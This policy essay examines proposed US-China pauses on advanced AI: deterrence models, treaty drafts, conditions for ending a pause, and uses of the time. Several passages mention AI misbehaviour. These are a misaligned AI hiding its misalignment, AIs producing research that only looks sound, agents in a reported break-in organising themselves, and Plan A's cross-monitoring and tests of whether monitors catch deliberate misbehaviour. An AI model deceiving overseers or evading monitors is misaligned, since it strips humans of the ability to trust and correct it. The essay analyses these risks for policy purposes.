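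This is plausible for a small country that depends on imported chips. It is less plausible for China and the United States, the coalition's two leaders, because an attack on a data centre in either country could start a war between nuclear powers. Sanctions between them are more realistic, and even modest ones would help. In Gan's example, if a country caught cheating also suffered a loss of 0.3, a fifth of what it gains from a joint pause, the agreement would remain possible until about month 23 instead of month 18.9. This assumes that the sanctions don't harm the country imposing them.

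Plan A's provision for destroying the data centres built under the deal addresses the growth of compute. If the deal collapsed after two years and both countries lost every chip made since it began, the follower would again need about 12 months to catch up instead of 5.74. The provision might also reassure a country that was afraid to let its rival build so much. But the destruction has to be quick, and neither country should be able to stop it at its own sites. The provision also does nothing about hidden chips, which a cheater would be relying on.

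### Why China might join, or refuse

Scher and colleagues say a deal must accommodate the strategic interests of both the United States and China. Under their draft, each country would have a seat on the executive council and could check compliance itself. The United States would also give up its lead in AI, which the drafters consider a drawback but a Chinese negotiator would presumably find attractive. Above all, Scher and colleagues think superintelligence built too early would threaten China too.

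Gan adds that a joint pause saves each country the cost of a race. This saving accounts for 0.6 of the 1.5 that each country gains from the pause, and the lower risk of catastrophe accounts for the other 0.9. Gan also points out that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake, and that the United States and the Soviet Union managed to limit their nuclear arms.

China has a reason to refuse a joint pause, which would keep it in second place for as long as the pause lasts. Gan's example hides this problem by assuming an even split of control. If the leader would instead win 60% of the control in a race, the follower gains less from pausing and is more tempted to cheat, and the agreement remains possible only until month 2.9.

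Chinese leaders might also doubt the danger. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at 10% whatever anyone did would still save money by pausing. But deterring it at a cost it would accept would take a response window of about 49 months, and the follower's window is 12 months at most. The same is true of an American president who isn't worried. Persuading both governments that the risk is real therefore matters more to the agreement than most of the terms they could negotiate.

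Inspections may deter even a country that believes in the danger from joining. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. For example, foreign inspectors who learn where a country keeps its chips also learn what to attack. Gan's model includes only the money and effort that monitoring takes, so a government that values secrecy would find an agreement less attractive than the model implies.

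American officials have their own reasons to avoid an agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent also thought that Chinese-made chips were probably many years behind. If he was right, an agreement would be easier to police because China would be slow to catch up if it cheated, but Washington would have less reason to want one.

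The United States could offer to sell China better chips in return for joining, but that would shorten the response window. Letting Chinese companies use chips remotely in monitored data centres would carry less of this risk, and Scher and colleagues' offer of access to infrastructure might allow it.

### Talks between the United States and China

When Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Nobody said which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side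 would have to tell the other. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short notice from the Chinese state news agency, confirmed both agreements and said the next round of talks would be in November.

The Trump-Xi summit produced no binding limits on AI. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

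On 10 November Bessent said the two countries expected to use the dialogue to share ways of testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither country promised to slow down. Shared tests could still help with a later pause, because two governments that measure danger the same way could agree more easily on when to stop. The incident channel might save time in a crisis, and in Gan's example each month of delay in responding takes about four months off the agreement.

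Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. The AI result he reported afterwards was that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Xinhua's account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention the military pledge. It reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence".

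A rule about who gives the order to attack would not restrict training, research or the number of chips. It does show that the two leaders can agree on a principle about AI while competing over the technology, but a principle without inspections requires much less of them than a pause would.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal to test the improvement in relations. In Gan's model, controls like these would make a pause easier to keep because the follower would take longer to catch up. Its catch-up time rises from 12 months to 13.5 if its own research slows by a quarter, and to 14.9 if diffusion is halved. But the controls may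 also make it harder to get China to agree to a pause. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

In 2027, Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

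The Compact as Burnham described it has no limit on compute or capability, so it is much closer to the first stage of a staged plan than to a pause. Disclosure and independent checks would give governments some of the information they need for a pause. A larger group might also help with the countries that Scher and colleagues worry could catch up while the United States and China paused. But the G20 has no inspectors, and its members would have to agree on who does the checks.

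Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before the British AI law that a parliamentary committee asked for in September (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). If the G20 negotiations go slowly, Britain's own binding rules may have to wait.

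## How long a pause would last and how it would end

A government considering a pause would want to know when it could start building again, but few plans cover this in detail. Finke, whose July 2026 paper is one of the few on the subject, thinks planners naturally worked on the restrictions first. Some people see the lack of agreement about how a pause would end as an obstacle to any deal.

China would be agreeing to stay in second place and the United States to stop extending its lead, and neither would know for how long. Governments may also change their minds about AI faster than about most other subjects. Finke therefore expects them to prefer a treaty with a plausible way out, and to be more likely to break a treaty without one.

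Proposed pauses range from six months, in the 2023 letter, to several decades. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would rather set up a halt that could last for decades and let leaders shorten it later. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he wasn't sure a decade would be enough, and that it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research.

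Because the length of a pause is so uncertain, it makes sense to tie its end to a relaxation condition, which must be met before governments loosen the limits. Finke assumes that the agreement caps training compute and that governments would raise the cap in steps before removing it altogether.

A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. Unless a research ban slowed those improvements, governments might have to decide whether to lower the cap long before anyone was ready to raise it.

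### Four tests for a relaxation condition

Finke judges possible conditions by four tests:

- **Accuracy:** the condition holds only once the dangers behind the pause are under control, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to block it.
- **Verifiability:** all the members can tell whether it holds.
- **Sovereignty:** each government keeps control of its own affairs, including a way to leave.
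- **Precedent:** earlier treaties have used something similar with success.

Accuracy and verifiability tend to conflict, because it is much harder to tell whether AI is safe than whether a date has passed. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic benefits from it.

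| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
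| Conditions that a later body will write | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke doesn't add up the grades, but if you do, which type comes first depends on how the four tests are weighted. With high as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, the fixed time limit comes first among the six fully graded types if all the tests count equally. If accuracy counts four times as much as precedent, sovereignty three times and verifiability twice, progress in preparedness comes first and the time limit ties for third. Negotiators should therefore choose a safety test over a date if they care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about avoiding arguments.

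Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members can end even a treaty with no relaxation condition if they all consent. A fundamental change that nobody foresaw can also sometimes justify leaving. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

A fixed end date is simple, but companies that expected the pause to end then could prepare for a burst of development afterward. They would also know when to lobby governments against renewing the pause.

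The absence of incidents is easier to manipulate as a condition for ending a pause, because someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause an incident. One database counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. A bigger problem is that governments would learn little from a year without incidents under restrictions about what would happen once the restrictions were lifted.

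A single global project would remove the pressure on companies to develop AI faster than their rivals. But if ending the pause required a particular country to join the project, that country could prolong the pause by staying out.

Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with problems such as cyberattacks and mass unemployment. Governments could appoint a council of experts to judge preparedness. The council might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the pause, but governments could disagree with the council about which risks matter and how cautious to be. Finke suggests the council could instead set specific problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and governments could relax the limits once researchers had solved them.

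Even a specific test can mislead. In one case Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When anyone could try, several people succeeded within five days. If attackers succeed at a constant rate, the first test's 3,000 hours without a success can rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one success per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a thousand people trying for an hour a day would succeed about once a day.

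### Five years, then new conditions

Under Finke's own proposal, the agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. The member countries would have to accept these conditions. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

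Finke expects some members to worry about AI much more than others and wants to avoid conditions that are too lax or too strict, so the organisation can't impose its conditions. But the pause ends by default, so a country that wants to resume only has to keep rejecting the conditions. Under the MIRI draft agreement, the pause instead continues by default because the agreement has no end date. Amending it takes a consensus of the executive council, so either the United States or China could keep the pause going alone.

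Whether a pause continues or ends by default can matter more than what the governments think. Suppose each of two governments is equally likely to want to continue the pause or end it, and decides independently. The pause then ends 25% of the time if both must agree to end it, and 75% of the time if both must agree to continue it.

Finke would also let a country leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it, and bases the figure on how fast companies can build data centres. If a country outside the agreement got enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and started building a data centre to house them, members would need to be out of the agreement before that country caught up. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but one company finished a frontier data centre in about four months, so the notice period should be no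 longer than four months. In a study of 86 international agreements, 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

The calculation assumes that the limit is roughly what a single American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. The MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP is far lower. Two thousand H100s running at half their maximum speed could reach it in under two weeks. They need only about two megawatts of power, so an outsider might fit them into an existing building. Under that limit, four months would be too long. But Finke would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outside country could realistically catch up, and Scher and colleagues expect a determined US-China coalition to ensure that none could.

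### How earlier treaties ended

Finke searched treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer for endings that a pause could copy. None of them defines success or expires when it is achieved. Their terms for ending mostly cover what happens when a country wants to leave before then.

| Treaty | Intended length | Notice for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
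| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Until at least the end of 1936 | Two years, with no reason needed | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, then a decision on renewal | Three months, citing extraordinary events | The members made it permanent in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months, citing extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
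| START (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months, citing extraordinary events | It expired in 2009; Russia suspended its part in the successor, New START, in 2023, and that treaty expired in 2026 |

The lack of success conditions is not surprising in weapons treaties, since a ban on biological weapons, for example, is meant to be permanent. An AI pause is supposed to end with development resuming, so arms control offers little help in planning how to end one.

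The treaties are more useful on how countries leave. A requirement to cite extraordinary events did not stop the United States or North Korea from leaving, since each government judged for itself whether its reasons were good enough. President George W. Bush said the missile treaty hindered the country's defence against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea blamed American hostility and a resolution by the international nuclear inspectors. Many countries still don't accept North Korea's withdrawal as valid, but it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

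Scher and colleagues anticipate this case and try to make leaving less attractive. Under their draft, a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other countries could still sabotage or attack its projects if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. A country that wanted to build superintelligence would be unlikely to give up its chips first, so the clause serves more to justify action against a country that leaves than to let countries leave.

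The two drafts differ because Finke worries that members would be stuck while an outsider caught up, whereas Scher and colleagues worry that one member would leave to race and the others would follow. A clause could address both concerns by letting members leave quickly only if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was close to the limit.

### The ozone treaties

Finke's idea of writing the conditions later comes from the ozone treaties. Countries signed the Vienna Convention in 1985, before they were certain enough to agree to specific measures. It committed them to research and to working out what to restrict, but set no binding limits on the chemicals that destroy ozone. The Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later. Nearly every country has joined both treaties, and none has left either.

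AI advances much faster than ozone depletion, so Finke reverses the order used for ozone. The restrictions would start on the first day, and the later text would set out how to loosen them. A delay in agreeing on that text would then deprive the world of some benefits of AI instead of leaving it unprotected. Negotiators would also have several years of evidence on how the restrictions affected safety research.

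The second step would probably be harder for AI. Scientists could measure the ozone layer, and their discovery of the hole over Antarctica, published two months after countries signed the Vienna Convention, gave governments an obvious reason to act. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes. Scientists have no comparable way to measure whether superintelligence would be safe, and AI companies have no substitute for it to sell. The ozone treaties show that countries can agree on details later, but they provide little evidence that countries could do so under a five-year deadline for a technology they were competing to build.

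### The conditions in actual plans

Scher and colleagues list several conditions that might justify lifting the limits. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, would have a record of solving problems over several years. Experts would agree that the researchers' methods worked for superintelligence. Governments would have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI, and a cautious, globally monitored project would be in place to build superintelligence. Leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

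These conditions address the right dangers, so they do fairly well on accuracy. But researchers would have to build their track record on models weaker than the ones that worry people, because the pause bans the stronger ones. Methods that worked for years on weaker models might still fail on the first superintelligence. The conditions are also hard to verify, since the drafters specify neither a number of years nor a measure of agreement among experts. They offer the conditions only as a suggestion, and the treaty's clause on duration leaves them out. In practice the pause would end when the United States and China agreed to end it, though the draft provides for a review conference every three years, open to all members. A country that disagreed would have little freedom to act, so the plan does badly on sovereignty.

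Plan A's 2040 restart date is the planners' guess at when alignment might be ready, and it isn't fixed. Rodriguez and Cox report that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment wasn't ready by then. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would need to be very certain that the AIs were fully aligned before giving them the final say over things like nuclear missiles. Superintelligence would have to meet a higher standard. The scenario has it follow soon after 2040 to keep the story moving, but if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should wait until then.

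Important evidence about whether the condition had been met would therefore come from the AIs themselves. By then they would have done most of the alignment research, so humans might struggle to check it without their help. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a misaligned AI might realise it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer needed to. Plan A tries to deal with this by having AIs from different companies and countries watch each other, and by testing whether its monitors catch AIs that behave badly on purpose. These checks should make the assessment more accurate, but a government that doubted the result would have no simple way to resolve its doubts. A country that gave AIs control of its nuclear weapons would also give up more sovereignty than any of the other plans would require.

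The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its ban after "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". Public support doesn't measure safety, though requiring it gives weight to risks that scientists might ignore, such as job loss. Polls could measure that support, but the AI Policy Institute's results show how much responses can depend on the alternatives offered. An international agreement would also need a rule for counting public support across countries, including some without free elections. Many of the experts relevant to a scientific consensus work for the companies that want to resume development. Finke suggests starting with a survey of American and Chinese experts on what they fear and which remedies look promising. The survey would at least show how much they disagree.

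| Plan | What must be true | Who decides | Default if they can't agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | Suggested conditions on alignment, misuse and a global project | The executive council, by consensus | The pause continues |
| Plan A | Great confidence that the AIs are aligned | The United States and China, with help from AIs | The pause continues |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified | The ban continues |
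| Finke's proposal | Conditions that a new body proposes during the pause | The member countries | The pause ends after five years |

### The fear that a pause would never end

One participant in the 2023 debate estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. This could happen if governments passed an indefinite ban, kept extending a temporary one, or set rules for new systems too strict for anyone to meet.

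The participant thought they would extend a temporary pause by default. If companies had to prove a system was safe, they might not manage it for decades, because an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination. Meanwhile, compute overhang would grow, and governments would become more afraid of ending the pause. People who wanted to protect their jobs might also campaign to keep it.

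Whaling is a closer precedent than arms control, because it involved a halt that countries might later lift. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season, and promised to consider other limits by 1990 after assessing whale stocks. Its scientists developed a method for calculating safe catches, which the commission accepted in 1994. But the members never agreed on the inspections that would go with it, and the limits are still zero. Changing them takes three quarters of the votes, and many members now oppose commercial whaling however many whales there are. Norway, which had formally objected to the halt, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume it too.

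Scientific progress was therefore not enough to end the whaling halt, because some countries had come to want it for other reasons. The countries that most wanted to resume found ways around the rule. Something similar could happen with an AI pause, except that a single country outside the agreement could do far more damage with superintelligence than with a whaling fleet.

Germany's nuclear moratorium became permanent much faster. In March 2011, days after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, the government took its oldest reactors offline for three months. That summer parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022, and the last three shut down in April 2023. But Germany had already decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and the government had extended the reactors' lives only shortly before the accident. The moratorium gave a strong anti-nuclear movement the chance to end nuclear power,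 so it is weaker evidence that a pause would become permanent for technologies without such a movement. AI may already face one, judging by the data-centre votes of November 2026.

Some temporary halts have ended, as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA did within about a year. There are too few cases, and they differ too much, to estimate the probability that an AI pause would end.

A pause could also make AI development hard to restart by driving away investors. The blogger wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that cheaper computation and growing investment drive AI progress. In the blogger's view, investment depends on momentum, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", leaving only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress. The blogger thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than taking a moderate risk of extinction.

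Compute growth could slow a lot. Gan assumes that compute now doubles every six months, while the price of computation has historically halved every two to three years. If compute grew only as fast as prices fell, an increase that now takes one year would take four to six. But under most of the plans, companies could still sell access to their existing models, and more than a billion people use AI, so much of the investment might survive. An AI winter would also make a pause easier to keep, because compute would grow more slowly.

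The winter argument also conflicts with the fear of a sudden jump when the pause ends. A winter would require investors to stop paying for chips, which would leave companies with fewer unused chips to exploit after the pause. A plan's opponents can raise either problem, but they shouldn't give both full weight.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) replies that a pause is unlikely to last an extremely long time, and that stopping dangerous AI too late would be far worse than stopping it for too long. Grace compares worrying about never restarting to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put it out in case you can never get warm again. Grace also argues that if AI is so useful, people won't forget about it and can decide for themselves later.

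This argument is more persuasive about centuries than about decades. The countries that wanted to resume whaling could not get three quarters of the votes, even though nobody had forgotten the issue. Ten extra years would also matter to someone with a disease that AI might help to cure. Grace's comparison of the stakes still holds for people who think extinction is likely, because restarting too late leaves survivors who can correct the mistake.

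The participant who feared an indefinite pause thought that keeping one for more than a few decades might require a global police state, because AI would eventually become cheap to train. Even if a ban made computer hardware ten times as expensive, falling prices would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. A critic replied that Western countries would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted that kind of rule. If the critic is right, a permanent pause is unlikely, and there is a greater risk that a pause would end too early.

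### The fear that a pause would collapse

Plan A puts more weight on the risk of collapse. It expects treaties to fail eventually, and its main example, the START treaties, lasted about thirty years. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* quotes it as saying that even a well-run full stop, called Plan S, would plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race. Plan A favors continuing to develop AI under joint control and pausing at the level of top human experts, so that the AIs can help with safety research while the deal lasts.

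Plan S is better than Plan A if the deal is stable, or if more capable AIs would add more danger than help. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, someone who had worked on the scenario for months thought it might be better to try for a stop of more than 25 years. Another option, which this person thought could often gain 15 to 30 years, was to restrict the supply of chips instead of concentrating on algorithms. Kokotajlo accepted that Plan S was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A.

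A longer pause would also delay any help AI might give in preventing nuclear war or engineered pandemics, as *Introducing Plan A* points out. As safety research reduces the risk from AI, these other risks eventually exceed it, and further delay does more harm than good.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the chance of collapse affects the best length. Suppose a careful joint restart today would have a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, and safety research halves that chance every five years. Each year of waiting brings a 0.2% chance of some unrelated catastrophe. It also brings a chance *c* that the deal collapses into a race, which ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. If *R* is the current risk of restarting, waiting is worthwhile as long as

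R × (ln 2)/5 > 0.002 × (1 − R) + c × (0.75 − R)

The left side is how fast research is reducing the risk of a restart, and the right side is the extra risk from waiting.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Best length of the pause |
|---|---|
| 0% | 24 years |
| 3% | 7 years |
| 10% | Under 2 years |

A deal with a 3% chance of collapsing each year would last about 33 years on average, close to the life of the START treaties. So even a deal that durable might justify a pause of only about seven years. The example leaves out the possibility that research done during the pause would also make a later race safer, in which case the pause should last longer.

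Planners can also try to make a collapse less harmful. Plan A would put the new data centres where their owners would have reason to destroy them if the deal broke down. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, China's would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia. In a breakdown, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its own chips to stop America from getting them. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia. It seems unlikely that either government would place its most valuable computers within reach of its rival's army, and the arrangement could make a crisis more violent. But Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that without something like it, countries might race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would otherwise have had.

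Raising the limits in small steps would help with both fears. An early increase would show that the pause can end, and a country that expected another increase soon would gain less by leaving. In Plan A, both countries do this in the early 2030s by raising a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. But an increase is hard to undo once people outside the monitored data centres have copied the new model's weights, so each one would have to be small enough to be safe even if that happened.

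## What the time would be used for

A condition for relaxing a pause will be met only if somebody works towards it during the pause. Bernie Sanders's appeal of 3 September 2026, *Pause AI Development NOW*, doesn't describe that work. It begins with messages that OpenAI's agents sent one another during the July break-in, such as "We should obey collective." Sanders then quotes the investigator Ajeya Cotra, who felt the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". He also quotes Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI and had described how the agents organised themselves into hierarchies. Sanders concludes that "We need an immediate PAUSE on advanced AI development".

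Patel disagreed with this use of his words. "I think pausing right now would increase the risk of AI takeover," he replied, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). He thought a pause might be important at some point, but asked "Pause to do what?" and said that anyone proposing one should have a clear reason.

Patel would support a pause just before an intelligence explosion, to make sure that the AIs about to start it were well monitored, robustly aligned and "capable enough to align their successors". If the pause came earlier, before AIs were that capable, humans would have to do most of the safety research. Meanwhile, Patel warned, computing infrastructure would keep accumulating, and a global pause would be hard to sustain. If the pause collapsed, developers would have far more chips for an intelligence explosion than they have now. A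 takeover would then be more likely than if nobody had paused, unless the pause had produced enough safety research to make up for the extra chips.

Sanders's bill answers Patel's question by setting up a regulator. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes a cabinet-level agency that would review models, monitor them for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities. Congress can create an agency at any time, but the agency can enforce the removal of a dangerous capability only if engineers know how to remove it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who opposes the bill's permanent ban, thinks a temporary pause may be needed until there are "much better ideas about regulation and alignment" (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). That aim is reasonable, but it leaves open where the ideas would come from.

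### When restraint buys safety

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes three things that a civilisation needs to develop AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to build more capable AI without disaster, risk evaluation is the ability to tell how dangerous the next step would be, and capability restraint is the ability to hold back when that step is too dangerous. Restraint only provides time. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, thinks the basic case for it is obvious, because at each stage developers need enough time to make sure the next AIs won't destroy humanity. AIs can do much of the research, but the amount of time available still matters.

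The halt also has to work well enough to provide that time. Carlsmith calls stopping all further progress "red-lighting" and warns that algorithmic improvements could limit how long it lasts. If governments can't keep up a complete global halt for long, they will soon need a way to do safety research during the pause and to approve further steps, which Carlsmith calls "green-lighting". Stopping now and working out the rest later is therefore safest if the halt is almost impossible to evade, but the evidence on hidden chips and secret research suggests it wouldn't be.

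### Short pauses for a single task

Some answers to Patel's question would need only months, at least in principle. In a November interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said he wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets, because otherwise China could steal the AI in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw it going wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the proposal as a pause until both security and alignment are ready. Including alignment could make the pause much longer, because alignment might take decades. It might also be much harder to confirm than security, which outsiders can test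 by trying to break in. Even security might not be quick, since Anthropic is still researching how to stop the best-resourced attackers.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). This plan would work if the companies could agree on standards before one of them abandoned the slowdown.

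A pause could also buy time for diplomacy. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that the United States should pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. The group thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead. Lifland is replying to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and believes AI can be built safely. For Lifland's plan to work, however, the lead would also have to last through the talks. If it allows a pause of 6 to 12 months, as the estimates by Scher and colleagues and by Gan suggest, a treaty that takes two years would come too late. Lifland's fallback is for America to resume as slowly as it can without losing to China.

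In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a pause that a single company could try. The company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and move the staff to alignment and product work. If no other company followed, it would start training again, which limits what it loses if the pause fails. But people who have spent years making models more capable may need months to become useful at alignment, and by then the company could have ended the pause and sent them back.

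### Plan A and AI that does the research

Plan A comes closest to the pause Patel would support, because its five-year pause would start only once AI is about as capable as top human experts and can help with safety research.

Stopping at the right level would be difficult. The planners' default estimate is that unrestrained progress would take AI from top-expert level to superintelligence in only two months, so misjudging a model's level by two months of progress could be fatal. If governments had already slowed progress tenfold, the same advance would take 20 months, which is one reason to slow down well before stopping.

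The five years would be well spent only if AI speeds up the whole of safety research, including the checking. Suppose AIs do their share of the work ten times as fast as humans. If they did all of it, five years would produce fifty years' worth of research. But if a fifth of the work consists of humans checking the results, and that part doesn't speed up, the total is

5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 18 years' worth

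If checking is half the work, the total falls to about nine. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why supporters of Plan A need both AI that is good at research and good methods for checking that research. Cutting the checks would be faster but riskier, because a misaligned AI could produce research that looked sound and wasn't. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes AIs will work out how to do so during the intelligence explosion, which Plan A would at least give them years to do.

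One admirer of Plan A thinks its planners say too little about who would pay for the research. The publication rule would weaken the incentive to invest in safety methods as well as capabilities, even though the plan succeeds only if researchers solve alignment. Governments could fund the work themselves or require each country to match the other's safety research, which also makes an agreement last longer in Gan's model.

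### Plan S and a complete halt

Lifland treats the MIRI draft, under which a pause could last for decades, as a version of Plan S, a full stop to AI progress. The AI Futures Project prefers a two-step version, in which governments would halt progress now because nobody knows where it is heading, and resume once the world had spent several years planning a safe way forward.

Under either version, researchers would have to rely on their own work, existing models and any theory they could develop. The research could take more than a decade, but some supporters of a halt think alignment is so hard that even a few years with expert-level AI wouldn't be enough. One of them suggested that people today might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. If alignment is that hard, a long halt is better than a few years with expert-level AI, even if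 research goes slowly, provided the agreement survives.

The time could be used for more than alignment research. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one of its writers listed several changes that would leave the world better prepared to build superintelligence in a few decades. By then, companies might have to prove that their systems are safe, the public might understand the issue better, and open-source lie detectors or monitoring that protects privacy might be widespread. None of these obviously requires more capable AI. Better verification would also make the pause easier to maintain, so it seems worth working on first.

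### Social reform and human enhancement

Krueger is more interested in social reform than in technical research. He thinks companies should pay people for their data, and that people should be able to appeal to a human when a machine makes an important decision about them. He also wants better ways of making collective decisions, because he sees poor collective decision-making as a root cause of the AI race.

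Governments could pass most of the consumer protections without a pause, so these are a weak reason for one. Collective decision-making is a better reason, because competition between companies and countries now sets the pace of AI. A pause wouldn't by itself make legislatures work better, so the time would be well spent only if governments used it to build institutions that could withstand that competition once development resumed.

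Others would use the time to make people more intelligent, for example through genetics or brain implants. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* treats this as a fallback in case researchers can't make enough progress on alignment. A commenter on Plan A gave it a much bigger role, arguing that nobody should make an important, irreversible decision while drunk or tired, and that humanity is in a similar state compared with what it could be. The commenter imagined raising everyone's intelligence by three standard deviations, which would make the average person more intelligent than all but about one in 740 people today.

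The scenario's writer replied that this would be almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60, because most people would have to accept the technology first. Producing a small number of very gifted children is more realistic, but a child conceived on the first day of the pause would need about 25 years to become a researcher. If an agreement has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 47% chance of lasting 25 years and a 16% chance of lasting 60. Enhanced people might also choose to build superintelligence, and build it sooner than others would, though supporters of enhancement expect most of them to be wiser than that. Enhancement is therefore a possible use of a very long pause, but a poor reason to expect a five-year pause to succeed.

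### Whether safety researchers need newer models

Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that safety research depends on feedback from increasingly capable models, so a pause would slow the research it was meant to help. Another sceptic doubted that even a one-year pause would do much good, because researchers also learn from how people use AI. A critic answered that a well-timed two-year pause would still cut the risk of a takeover.

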